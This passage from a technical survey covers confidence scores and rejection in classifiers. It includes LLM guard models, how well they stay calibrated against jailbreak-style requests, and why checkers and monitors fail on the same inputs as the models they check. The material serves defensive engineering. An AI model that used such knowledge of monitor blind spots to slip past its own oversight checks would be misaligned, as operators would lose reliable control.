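The shifts above happen by accident, but an attacker can also search for small input changes that make a network choose the wrong class with a high score. In the last row of the CIFAR-10 table, the altered images had a mean score of 1.000, and the threshold accepted all of them. The AUROC for telling unaltered images from altered ones was 0.034, so the unaltered image had the higher score in only about 3% of pairs. Raising the threshold would therefore reject unaltered images first.

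These results come from networks with no special protection. Hein and colleagues lowered the mean score of such images to 0.63 by training a network to give low scores on noise. But a selective risk measured on ordinary inputs does not limit the error rate on inputs an attacker selects, because the attacker can choose to submit only the kinds of input that the system gets wrong.

### Language models as safety classifiers

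Companies use guard models to block harmful chatbot requests and answers, so attackers have a reason to look for the guards' errors. A guard typically outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and researchers compute its confidence by applying softmax to the logits of those two words. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured nine guards on twelve benchmarks. The average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% for answers. On one set of requests, most predictions from Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard had confidence scores between 0.9 and 1.

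Calibration also varied with the chatbot whose answers the guard was checking. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers from Llama2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. If an operator replaces the chatbot, a threshold chosen for the old one may therefore no longer work.

Liu and colleagues also tested requests written to evade chatbot safeguards. WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% on them, and they treat this high ECE as a reason to doubt its reliability. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests it found with the share of its alarms that were right, was 92.8%, so at most 13.4% of its predictions were wrong. Overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 21 of the 35 points must come from confidence scores that were too low. A high ECE under attack therefore doesn't prove that a classifier makes many overconfident errors.

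Lek and colleagues measure the overconfident error rate, which is the share of all test messages that a guard misclassifies with a score above 0.9. This equals the residual error rate at that threshold. Of the guards they tested, Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe messages above safe ones, yet it had a high overconfident error rate. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each predict the words of the message. It had fewer overconfident errors and a lower ECE (0.0875 against 0.1384). But dividing any guard's logits by a large enough temperature would also push the scores of its errors below 0.9, so these results don't prove that LLaDA-Guard identifies its errors better. A fairer test would compare error rates at equal coverage.

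Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can have a more severe problem. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one such guard for conversations with images and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. This is probably because the reasoning already determines the verdict, which makes the final word almost certain given the preceding text. The operator then has little room to adjust the threshold. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless messages, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful ones.

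A threshold can also become too strict. *UniGuard* (2026) tests guards on ordinary chats, AI agents' actions and messages that come with a written policy. It reports that an uncalibrated guard's scores shifted between these settings, so a tuned threshold would have sent most cases to human review. The accepted predictions were very accurate only because they were few and easy.

Confidence scores sometimes still rank predictions well after a data shift has left them poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to estimate whether a guard's decision is right, and tests them on datasets they were not trained on. The best ECE was 0.206, an average gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, yet the AUROC was high for every model. An operator could use such a model with a new threshold set on labelled examples from the new source, but not with a threshold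 computed from costs.

### When rejection removes most errors

On ordinary test data, most errors have low confidence scores. The simple thresholds of Scholz and colleagues caught about four fifths of the errors. Na's guard, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3% before any correction. Rejecting the less confident half of its decisions lowered the error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%, because the rejected half contained 84% of the errors. The error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images, so the guard was still wrong on about one in twelve of the images it accepted.

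Large pretrained models often do better. The ImageNet transformer mentioned earlier, for example, met a 1% limit at nearly half coverage. The benefit of size is less clear under shift. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 networks, neither accuracy nor calibration improved on moderately or strongly altered images. But those networks were small and trained only on CIFAR-10, so the result may not carry over to models pretrained on much more varied images, since fewer inputs are unlike their training data.

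Some apparent overconfident errors are mistakes in the test labels. If 0.5% of the labels in the top group of the worked example were wrong, they would account for about 30 of the 50 errors. Someone should check the labels of the highest-scoring errors before concluding that the classifier needs a better confidence score.

Whether rejection is good enough often depends on the error limit. The classifier in the worked example rejects 90% of its errors at a threshold of 0.999 and meets a 1% limit on selective risk with 60.5% coverage, but it can't meet a 0.1% limit. Rejection tends to work when errors come from inputs that lie between two known classes, when the inputs resemble the test data and when the limit is moderate. It is much less dependable for errors caused by unknown objects, systematic label mistakes or attackers, because those errors needn't lie near a boundary between classes.

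The tests of Jev's highest-scoring answers showed that even a single model's error rate on such answers varies with the task. A designer therefore has to count the errors among the highest-scoring predictions on labelled inputs from the place where the system will run. A 0.1% limit on the error rate allows an average of only one error per thousand accepted predictions, so the count requires several thousand labels. The count also can't cover kinds of input that nobody has collected yet.

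## Methods that add information to the confidence score

In the last section's worked example, 50 errors and 6,000 correct predictions all scored above 0.999. A system needs information beyond the softmax score to reject those errors and keep the correct predictions. Rabanser and Papernot used loss predictors to find such information in the features of some networks. Other researchers have looked for it in the logits, in changes to training, in disagreement between networks, in past errors and in the distance to the training data. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Some reuse numbers that the network has already computed, while others run the network 50 times for each input.

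### The logits, used differently

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is a difference between two quantities:

log(top score) = z_max − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum logit method uses only z_max as the confidence score, and the energy method uses only log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Neither adds noticeable computation, because the network computes the logits anyway. Both methods can detect some unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of a classifier for cows and camels, a clear cow has logits of 9 and 3, a screwdriver has logits of −8 and −14, and both get a softmax confidence of 0.998. Their energy scores are about 9 and −8, so a threshold of 0 rejects only the screwdriver.

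The chance of confusing two known classes depends on the difference between the maximum logit and the energy score, which neither score gives on its own. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* compares confidence scores for ImageNet classifiers on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. For the transformer ViT-B/16, the average AUROC was 0.85 with softmax, 0.80 with the maximum logit and 0.77 with energy.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, instead discard the overall size of the logits. They subtract the mean from every logit, divide by the p-norm and use the largest result as the score:

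score = (z_max − z̄) / ‖z − z̄‖ₚ, where ‖v‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |vⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

One method subtracts the mean logit from each logit, divides the results by their p-norm, and uses the largest as the confidence score. The value of p is the one that minimizes AURC on labelled data. With p = 2, the logits (4, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 2) both score 0.77, whereas their highest softmax probabilities are 0.84 and 0.98. This method removes information about the size of the logits and adds none, which helps when that size varies for reasons unrelated to the chance of error.

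In tests on 84 ImageNet classifiers, this reduced a normalised version of AURC by up to 62%, and choosing p took no more than one labelled image per class. The gains persisted under distribution shift. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the accurate network that could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage in the study by Galil and colleagues, reached 98% at 55.3% coverage after normalisation. The small transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, using its ordinary softmax score, reached 98% at only 36.2% coverage, so a designer who chose it because of the original scores would have chosen the worse network. Cattelan and Silva found that once they had tuned the scores, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed with rejection.

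Normalisation can't detect the screwdriver, though. Subtracting the mean gives the cow and the screwdriver the same logits, 3 and −3, so they get the same score for every p.

### Changes to training

SelectiveNet gives the network an extra output, g(x), between 0 and 1, which represents the decision to accept. Training minimises

Σᵢ g(xᵢ)ℓᵢ / Σᵢ g(xᵢ) + λ max(0, c − mean of g)²,

where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i and c is the coverage that the designer wants. The fraction is a smooth version of selective risk, and the other term penalises the network for accepting too little. A further output has to classify every example, so that the network doesn't neglect the ones it rejects. The method adds almost nothing to the run time, but the designer has to fix the coverage before training.

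Deep Gamblers treats classification as a bet. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve r. If it bets p on the true class, it receives o × p and keeps the reserve, and the loss is −log(o × p + r). With o = 2, the loss is 0 if the network reserves everything, −0.69 if it bets everything on the right class, and infinite if it bets everything on a wrong class.

Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, prove that the payoff k has to lie between 1 and the number of classes. If k is lower, the best choice is always to reserve everything, and if it is higher, to reserve nothing. Their formula for an ideal network gives a best reserve of 2(1 − p) when k = 2, up to a maximum of 1, where p is the true probability of the most probable class. For the stop sign with a probability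 of 0.844, the reserve is 0.31. The reserve falls as p rises, so it ranks predictions in the same order as Chow's rule, except that predictions with p below 0.5 all tie.

With a higher payoff, the order can differ. For three classes and k = 2.5, true probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) give a reserve of 0.50, while (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) give 0.83. The chance of being right is 0.5 in both cases. Ni and colleagues found the same defect in separately trained rejectors.

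Butt and colleagues tested the method on 266,170 reports about medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration. Rejecting 10% of the predictions cut the error rate by 48% compared with accepting all of them, but this doesn't establish that the reserve ranks predictions better than softmax. According to Cattelan and Silva, a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues compared softmax with several methods that have a dedicated rejection output. After training with these methods, rejection worked better with the maximum softmax probability than with the dedicated output. The methods may therefore train a better classifier, even if the extra output is not a better confidence score.

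Self-adaptive training gradually replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the network's own predictions. At each update, the new target might be 0.9 times the old target plus 0.1 times the current prediction. If the network repeatedly predicts a different class from the label, the labelled class loses probability in the target. In the version for rejection, the lost probability goes to an extra "reject" class. The method slightly reduced the selective classification gap in Rabanser's experiments, but the network's confident mistakes can overwrite correct labels.

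Zhu and colleagues look for flat minima, which are settings of the parameters around which small changes barely raise the loss. They argue that a network at a flat minimum needs wide margins on the examples it gets right, because a small change in the parameters would turn narrow margins into errors. It should therefore keep high confidence on correct predictions and lose confidence on wrong ones. They combine two existing techniques:

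- Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of the parameters from many late stages of training.

Training takes about twice as long, but the finished network runs at its normal speed. Zhu and colleagues report better ranking than with the other methods they tried, including on datasets with rare classes and on shifted images.

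*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) built on this with a longer recipe that also blends and alters the training images. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images mixed with images of similar but unknown classes. With the softmax score, AURC fell from 0.202 to 0.173. Accuracy on the known classes also rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the gain comes from having fewer errors to reject.

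### Several networks or samples

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that share an architecture but start training from different random parameters. The system averages their softmax outputs, predicts the class with the highest average and uses that average as the confidence score.

Suppose an ensemble averages the outputs of two networks that classify a road sign, and the confidence threshold is 0.9. The first network outputs 0.97 for stop, 0.02 for yield and 0.01 for no entry. The second outputs 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01. Either network's prediction would pass the threshold on its own, but at least one of them is wrong. The averages are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, all below the threshold, so the ensemble rejects the prediction.

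Now suppose both networks misclassify a damaged yield sign as a stop sign, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98. The average is 0.975, so the system accepts the error. Adding more networks helps only if some of them classify the sign differently. If nine of ten networks give "stop" a score of 0.975 and one gives it 0.03, the average is 0.88 and the system rejects the prediction. One network with a different output can also cause the system to reject a correct prediction.

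An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one, in training and in use. The evidence for ensembles is fairly strong. They had the smallest selective classification gaps in Rabanser's experiments and the best calibration on shifted images in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments. But Cattelan and Silva cite several studies suggesting that ensembles are just better predictors, with no special ability to estimate uncertainty. A fair test would therefore compare an ensemble with a single larger network that needs the same amount of computation.

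Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, runs each input many times and averages the outputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) used 50 runs per input, which is too slow for many real-time systems. The runs also share one set of trained parameters, so they are more likely than separately trained networks to repeat a confident mistake.

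The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It estimates how far the parameters could move before the network fits the training data noticeably worse. The result is a normal distribution over the parameters, centred on the trained values, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Because H is enormous for a whole network, engineers often apply the method only to the last layer. With two classes, the top logit's lead then has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the average score is approximately

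1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πs²/8))).

This helps with inputs far from the training data. In the earlier example, the lead grew as 0.3α + 0.2 when the input moved outwards by a factor α, and the score reached 0.9999 at α = 30. If the standard deviation grows as 0.3α, the score at α = 30 is only 0.83 and stays near that value however much farther the input moves. If the standard deviation grows only as 0.1α, the score levels off at 0.99, which would still be above many rejection thresholds. The distribution also covers only parameters close to the trained ones, whereas ensemble members can reach quite different solutions.

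### Noise and lack of knowledge

Ensembles are popular partly because they seem to separate two kinds of uncertainty, which *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) defines in the standard way. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and would remain even if we knew the true class probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, so more training data can reduce it.

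The usual way to separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge is to compare entropies across several networks. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged output. The average entropy of their individual outputs counts as noise. The difference between the two measures how much the networks disagree, and counts as lack of knowledge.

| Case | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Noise | Lack of knowledge |
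|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.03, 0.96, 0.01) | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Shared doubt | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Shared mistake | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

A system that rejects uncertain predictions needs the total uncertainty, because a prediction with a 50% chance of being wrong is equally risky whatever the reason. Separating disagreement between the models from uncertainty common to all of them is more useful for deciding what to do afterwards. More training images might help when the models make confident but conflicting predictions, but they wouldn't help if every prediction is uncertain because the sign is too dirty to read.

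Researchers dispute whether such numbers separate noise from lack of knowledge. In the shared mistake, both networks lack knowledge about damaged yield signs, yet the measured lack of knowledge is practically zero. The definitions also conflict. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz relate epistemic uncertainty to how unusual an input is compared with the training data. By that definition, an unusual image on which every network agrees has high epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy split gives it almost none. Noise also depends on how the images are taken, since a sharper camera could make the dirty sign readable. Butt and colleagues call the uncertainty in their reserve epistemic, but their formula gives a positive reserve even to an ideal network that knows the true class probabilities, and the standard definition counts that part as noise.

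Evidential networks are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single run by predicting a distribution over class probabilities. Hofman and colleagues found that two such methods did worse than an ordinary network at rejecting errors and were among the worst at detecting unknown classes. They think this supports recent criticism of how these networks represent lack of knowledge.

Two scores can also reach the same selective risk by rejecting different inputs. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) simulated videos of pairs of vesicles, tiny fluid-filled sacs that may be connected by a thin, often invisible neck. They trained one model to predict the next frame for connected pairs and another for separate pairs. The model with the smaller prediction error determines the class, and the difference between the errors is the confidence score. At 80% coverage, selective risk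 was 3.80%, compared with 3.82% for an ensemble of ordinary classifiers. But the share of rejected videos that had too little evidence to decide was 4 percentage points higher than for the ensemble. This is useful if a person reviews the rejected cases, because they can look for more evidence. The test on real vesicles had only 11 cases, which is too few to confirm the result.

### A second model that predicts errors

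ConfidNet is a small network that uses the classifier's features to estimate the true class probability, which is the softmax probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The correct class is known during training, so this probability can be used as the target. If the sign classifier outputs 0.844 for stop and 0.114 for yield, the target is 0.844 when the image shows a stop sign and 0.114 when it shows a yield sign. The maximum softmax probability is 0.844 in both cases, so it can't separate the right prediction from the wrong one, but an accurate estimate of the target could.

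Even perfect estimates of the target would not rank every correct prediction above every error. With K classes, a prediction is always correct if its target is above 0.5 and always wrong if its target is below 1/K, but between those values the two can overlap. For example, a correct prediction with the output (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) has a target of 0.40, while an error with the output (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) has a higher target, 0.44, if the second class is the true one.

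Zhu and colleagues identify a more serious problem: accurate classifiers make few errors on their training data. If a classifier gets 99.9% of 50,000 training images right, ConfidNet has only 50 errors to learn from. Nearly all its targets are then close to 1, so it can reach a low loss by giving every input a high score. The classifier makes more errors on images it wasn't trained on, such as 300 on 5,000 images at 94% accuracy. But if ConfidNet is trained on those images, the designer needs others to set the threshold.

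Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, start from the softmax score and learn a correction to it. Their method, RED, works as follows:

1. Give every right prediction in the labelled data a target of 1 and every wrong one a target of 0.
2. Subtract the maximum softmax probability from the target. A right prediction scored 0.95 leaves a residual of 0.05, and a wrong one leaves −0.95.
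3. Fit a Gaussian process to the residuals. This is a statistical model that predicts a value for a new input from similar labelled inputs. RED measures similarity by both the input and all the softmax outputs.
4. For a new input, add the predicted residual to the maximum softmax probability.

Suppose a new image scores 0.95 and resembles labelled images that also scored 0.95, but the classifier got only 60% of those right. Their average residual is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.95 = −0.35, and adding this to 0.95 gives a new score of 0.60. The Gaussian process also returns a variance, which is high when few labelled inputs are similar to the new one.

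Qiu and Miikkulainen compared eight scores on 125 datasets, nearly all from a public collection of mostly small data tables, and ranked the scores by AUROC on each dataset. RED had the best average rank (1.65), followed by the maximum softmax probability (2.80). Entropy averaged 3.26 and ConfidNet 5.97. ConfidNet's result shows that learning to predict errors doesn't guarantee an improvement on softmax. Ranks don't measure how large RED's advantage was. A Gaussian process needs a lot of computation when there are many examples, so RED uses an approximation.

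RED can leave the confidence score too high for unfamiliar inputs. An image of a screwdriver resembles no labelled image of a cow or camel, but its softmax output, 0.998 for cow, matches that of many clear cows. The correction then depends mainly on those cows, so the score stays high. The variance should also be high, but this helps only if the designer sets a limit on it.

### Distance to the training data

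Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, check whether an input lies close to training examples of the predicted class. They first remove the training examples in sparse regions, which may be outliers or have wrong labels. The trust score is then

distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

If the classifier predicts stop for an image at a distance of 2 from the stop signs and 6 from the yield signs, the score is 3. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.33. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, a high score means that the prediction probably matches that of the best possible classifier. The prediction may still be wrong, because even the best classifier is often wrong on dirty signs. The ratio also ignores how far the image is from both classes, so an image at distances of 200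 and 600 also has a trust score of 3.

Other methods measure the distance itself, usually between feature vectors. The nearest-neighbour method uses the average distance to the k closest stored examples. The Mahalanobis distance to class k is

√((h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)),

where h is the feature vector, μₖ is the class's mean and Σ is the covariance of the features. It gives less weight to directions in which the features normally vary a lot. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that both methods avoid the growing confidence far from the data that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, but they require extra computation or a stored set of examples.

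*A Canary in the Neural Mine* tests these scores on its altered and unusual ImageNet images. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones with three networks. The last row is the paper's own method.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
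| Nearest neighbours | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Softmax combined with a residual distance | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The Mahalanobis distance did fairly well on ConvNeXt-B but worse than random scores on ViT-B/16, possibly because some networks' features don't fit the single covariance it assumes. Its performance on one network may therefore be a very poor guide to its performance on another.

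Distances between feature vectors still contain information that the softmax score lacks. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, and at any given input, small changes in 767 independent directions leave the maximum softmax probability practically unchanged. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* argues that ordinary distances add little because they mostly reflect how the classes differ, which softmax already uses. Its method therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, then uses the remaining directions to measure the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training example of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax score to percentiles and takes a weighted average of their logarithms, with the weight chosen on ordinary labelled images.

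The combined score's excess AURC was at least as good as softmax's in 382 of 385 tests and only slightly worse in the other three. The gains were largest for networks whose softmax scores ranked predictions poorly, so a designer can estimate the benefit by measuring softmax AUROC on ordinary images. For example, one version of ViT-B/16 had a softmax AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images and gained 0.08 percentage points on shifted ones, while another had 0.865 and gained 0.42. The method takes about 50 microseconds per image on a graphics card and 0.6 GB of memory. It can't detect an input whose features are typical of the wrong class, such as a damaged yield sign that the network represents just like a stop sign.

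Combining softmax with a distance can also make the ranking worse. *ShiftGuard* (2026) added an ordinary feature distance to softmax and entropy for a ten-class image classifier, which made error detection worse. Most of that classifier's errors were confusions between similar animals, most often between dogs and cats. An image of a cat that looks like a dog can be close to many training images of dogs, so its distance does little to help detect the error.

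### Why unknown classes need a different score

Scores designed to detect unknown classes often rank errors on known classes badly, as described earlier. Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by writing down the best rule for each task. For errors on known classes it is Chow's rule. For unknown classes, with equal costs for both kinds of mistake, the best rule accepts an input when

p(x | known) / p(x | unknown) > share of unknown inputs / share of known inputs.

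Suppose a classifier uses one measurement, x, to distinguish two equally common classes. x is normally distributed with a mean of −2 in one class and 2 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. An object of an unknown class has x = 6.

| x | Probability of the likelier known class | Density of known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.057 |
| 4.2 | above 0.9999 | 0.018 |
| 6.0 | above 0.9999 | 0.00007 |

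A density score correctly ranks the unknown object last, but it also ranks an input at 0.2, with a 31% chance of error, above a known input at 4.2 with almost no chance of error. The class probability ranks those two inputs correctly but gives the unknown object the highest score. Each score is accurate for what it measures. The class probability does detect unknown objects that lie between two known classes, which is why softmax is a reasonable baseline for both tasks.

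Benchmarks have helped to hide this conflict. Jaeger and colleagues criticise tests for unknown inputs because they reward a confidence score for separating images by source dataset, even when the score is high for a misclassified image from the familiar dataset. They also warn that AUROC is a poor way to compare methods that change the classifier, because it can improve when the classifier makes more errors with low confidence scores.

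### Combining the two kinds of score

A deployed classifier receives both kinds of input, and any prediction for an unknown class is an error. The chance that a prediction is right is therefore a product:

P(right | x) = P(known class | x) × max P(class | x, known class)

SIRC, by Xia and Bouganis, combines the softmax score p with s, a measure of how typical the input's features are. It multiplies the shortfall, 1 − p, by 1 + exp(−b(s − a)), where a is three standard deviations below the mean of s on known inputs and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation. For a typical input the factor is about 1.05, so the ranking of ordinary inputs hardly changes. For an input whose s is six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is about 21, which lowers a softmax score of 0.998 to 0.958. If the softmax score has been rounded to exactly 1, the shortfall is 0 and multiplying it has no effect.

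Li and colleagues tested four versions of SIRC on mixtures of known and unknown images. When the known images came from CIFAR-100 and the unknown images were very different, SIRC reduced AURC from 0.368 with softmax to between 0.350 and 0.355. When the unknown images were similar, it reduced AURC only from 0.203 to about 0.199. With an ImageNet transformer, all four versions were slightly worse than softmax.

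Li and colleagues propose two thresholds, one on the softmax score and one on a score for unknown inputs, and accept a prediction only if both scores pass. In their main results, they choose the best pair of thresholds on the test data. The possible pairs include those that ignore one of the scores, so two thresholds can't do worse than one by this measure. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by choosing the thresholds on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then testing them on CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. They report F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of known inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. F1 was 24.4% with softmax alone, 24.9% with the other score alone and 26.0% with both. Thresholds chosen on the test data would have given 31.9%, so the mismatch between the thresholds and the new mixture lowered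 F1 more than the additional score raised it.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object to a separate threshold on unfamiliarity because it ignores how clear the classification is. Their method, unified uncertainty calibration, turns unfamiliarity into the logit of an extra class, "unknown":

1. Measure how unfamiliar each input in a labelled set of known inputs is, for example by its distance to the training data.
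2. Relabel the 5% most unfamiliar inputs as "unknown".
3. Fit a function that converts the unfamiliarity of an input into a logit, by minimising cross-entropy on the relabelled set.
4. For a new input, apply softmax to the ordinary logits and the new one together.

The score for a known class is its ordinary softmax probability multiplied by the probability that the input is not unknown, as in the formula above. Suppose images of a cow in an odd pose and a screwdriver are equally unfamiliar, so a single threshold on unfamiliarity would treat them alike. Both get an "unknown" logit of 5. The cow's known-class logits are 9 and 3, so it still scores 0.98 for cow. The screwdriver's are −8 and −14, so nearly all the probability goes to "unknown".

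The method needs no real examples of unknown classes, and Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report better results on several ImageNet benchmarks than with a separate threshold. However, the 5% of inputs that it relabels belong to known classes, and the classifier may get most of them right. The "unknown" probability is therefore calibrated to an arbitrary share of unusual known inputs, which could be quite different from the real share of unknown objects on a road.

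In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) trains networks to have low confidence on unfamiliar examples, but this training can harm performance on known classes. Huang then adds a selector that rejects inputs whose confidence scores it predicts will be badly calibrated.

### Results of the large comparisons

Jaeger and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods from all these lines of research, including entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and scores for unknown inputs. They tested the methods on ordinary data, corruptions such as blur, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. The test images included tissue samples and wildlife photographs. Plain maximum softmax probability performed best overall on AURC, which they used to judge every method so that changes in accuracy would count as well as ranking.

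Later results are mostly similar. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* found that none of 18 alternatives to softmax was reliably better across five ImageNet networks. SIRC came closest, but it matched or beat softmax in only 289 of 385 tests. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and reaches a similar conclusion. It cites a benchmark on shifted medical images in which no single score was best in every setting.

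The softmax score has a clear advantage in these tests because training optimises it directly to tell the known classes apart, but that isn't enough to meet a strict error limit. The version of softmax a study uses as the baseline also matters, as the repair of EfficientNet-V2-XL showed.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. Galil and colleagues compared classifiers and found that a group of vision transformers did better than all the others. One of these transformers kept 95% accuracy while accepting 80% of the images. Softmax AUROC differed by up to 0.11 between their networks, whereas the combined score in the table above added less than 0.01. However, different networks misclassify different inputs, so these two figures aren't directly comparable.

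Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and three training runs each. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting errors. Some methods beat it, and how their ensembles were built seemed to matter more than how they represented uncertainty. A deep ensemble was clearly better than the single network at detecting images very different from the training classes. An engineer therefore has a stronger reason to run several networks when expecting many unfamiliar objects than when expecting mostly known classes, where the gain may be small.

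## Self-checking and independent checking

A designer can add a component that checks the classifier's predictions and blocks suspicious ones. Premise 4 of the argument for rejection requires this check to fail on different inputs than the classifier does. If the check accepts exactly the errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, it uses resources without making the system safer.

### Self-checking in hardware and in classifiers

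In fault-tolerant engineering, a self-checking component tests its own work while it runs. Khokhar and colleagues describe two common forms. One runs a library of test routines at regular intervals, and the other contains duplicates that do the same task and compare their results. The system treats a component as broken if it fails a test, and runs further checks or moves to a safe state if the duplicates disagree.

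Duplicates are good at revealing faults that affect one copy at a time, such as a damaged chip, but they don't reveal mistakes in the design. Suppose a car runs the same trained network on two processors. A fault in one processor makes the outputs differ. When both processors work properly, the two copies agree on every image, including images of signs that the network misreads.

A program that computes a square root can check its answer by squaring it and comparing the result with the original number. A sign classifier has no such test, because no simple calculation turns the answer "stop" back into the image. The self-checking classifier that Khokhar and colleagues describe instead checks its prediction using a number from the same computation, such as the input's distance from the boundary between two classes. As a result, if the network represents a damaged yield sign as a typical stop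 sign, it predicts the wrong class with high confidence.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal monitors, which are part of the model, from external monitors, which are separate components that examine the model's input, internal representation or output. An external monitor isn't necessarily independent, because it can still make the same mistakes as the model.

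### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 1% and a checker misses 10% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any of the classifier's errors, the system accepts wrong predictions on 1% × 10% = 0.1% of inputs.

Now suppose half of the classifier's errors come from a flaw that the checker shares. For example, both may have learned from images in which annotators labelled faded stop signs as yield signs. The checker then misses all of those errors and 10% of the others:

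0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 1% × 0.10 = 0.55%.

Engineers call a failure of two components on the same input, often for the same reason, a common-mode failure. If ε is the classifier's error rate, s the share of its errors that come from a shared flaw, and m the checker's miss rate on the others, the residual error rate is

ε × (s + (1 − s) × m).

Improving the checker has little effect when s is large. Reducing m from 10% to 1% lowers the residual error rate only from 0.55% to 0.505%, and no value of m brings it below 0.5%. A cruder checker that misses 30% of errors but shares no flaw with the classifier leaves a residual error rate of 0.3%.

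The designer can avoid the wrong answer of 0.1% by measuring the checker's miss rate on the classifier's own errors. That rate is 55%, and using it gives the correct result. The 10% figure could come from a test on other errors, such as those made by an older classifier or on artificially altered images.

The errors that a classifier and its checker have in common depend on what the two share. If they share training data, they learn from the same wrong labels and lack examples of the same classes. If the checker receives only the classifier's features, it can't distinguish two images with identical features. If a damaged yield sign has the same features as a stop sign, for example, the checker accepts the yield sign whenever it accepts the stop sign. If the two share all their weights, the checker also relies on any misleading feature that the classifier has learned.

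Two models can fail together even without a shared flaw, because some inputs are hard for any model. Suppose 90% of signs are clean and every model reads them correctly. The other 10% are dirty, and each model independently misreads a dirty sign with probability 0.1. Each model's error rate is 1%, so multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%. The actual rate at which both are wrong is 10% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times as high. More generally, let θ(x) be the chance that a model trained in this way misclassifies input x. The chance that two such models are both wrong is

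E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two error rates. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so separately trained models of the same kind fail together at a higher rate than that product.

### Disagreement and double fault

Khokhar and colleagues use two measures of how differently two classifiers behave: disagreement, the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, and double fault, the share that both misclassify. Khokhar and colleagues also add a third measure, double reject, the share of inputs on which both classifiers withhold their prediction.

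With two classes and no rejections, the measures are linked:

disagreement = ε₁ + ε₂ − 2 × double fault,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two error rates. If both classifiers have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the double fault is 1% and the disagreement 18%. If they make exactly the same errors, the double fault is 10% and the disagreement is 0.

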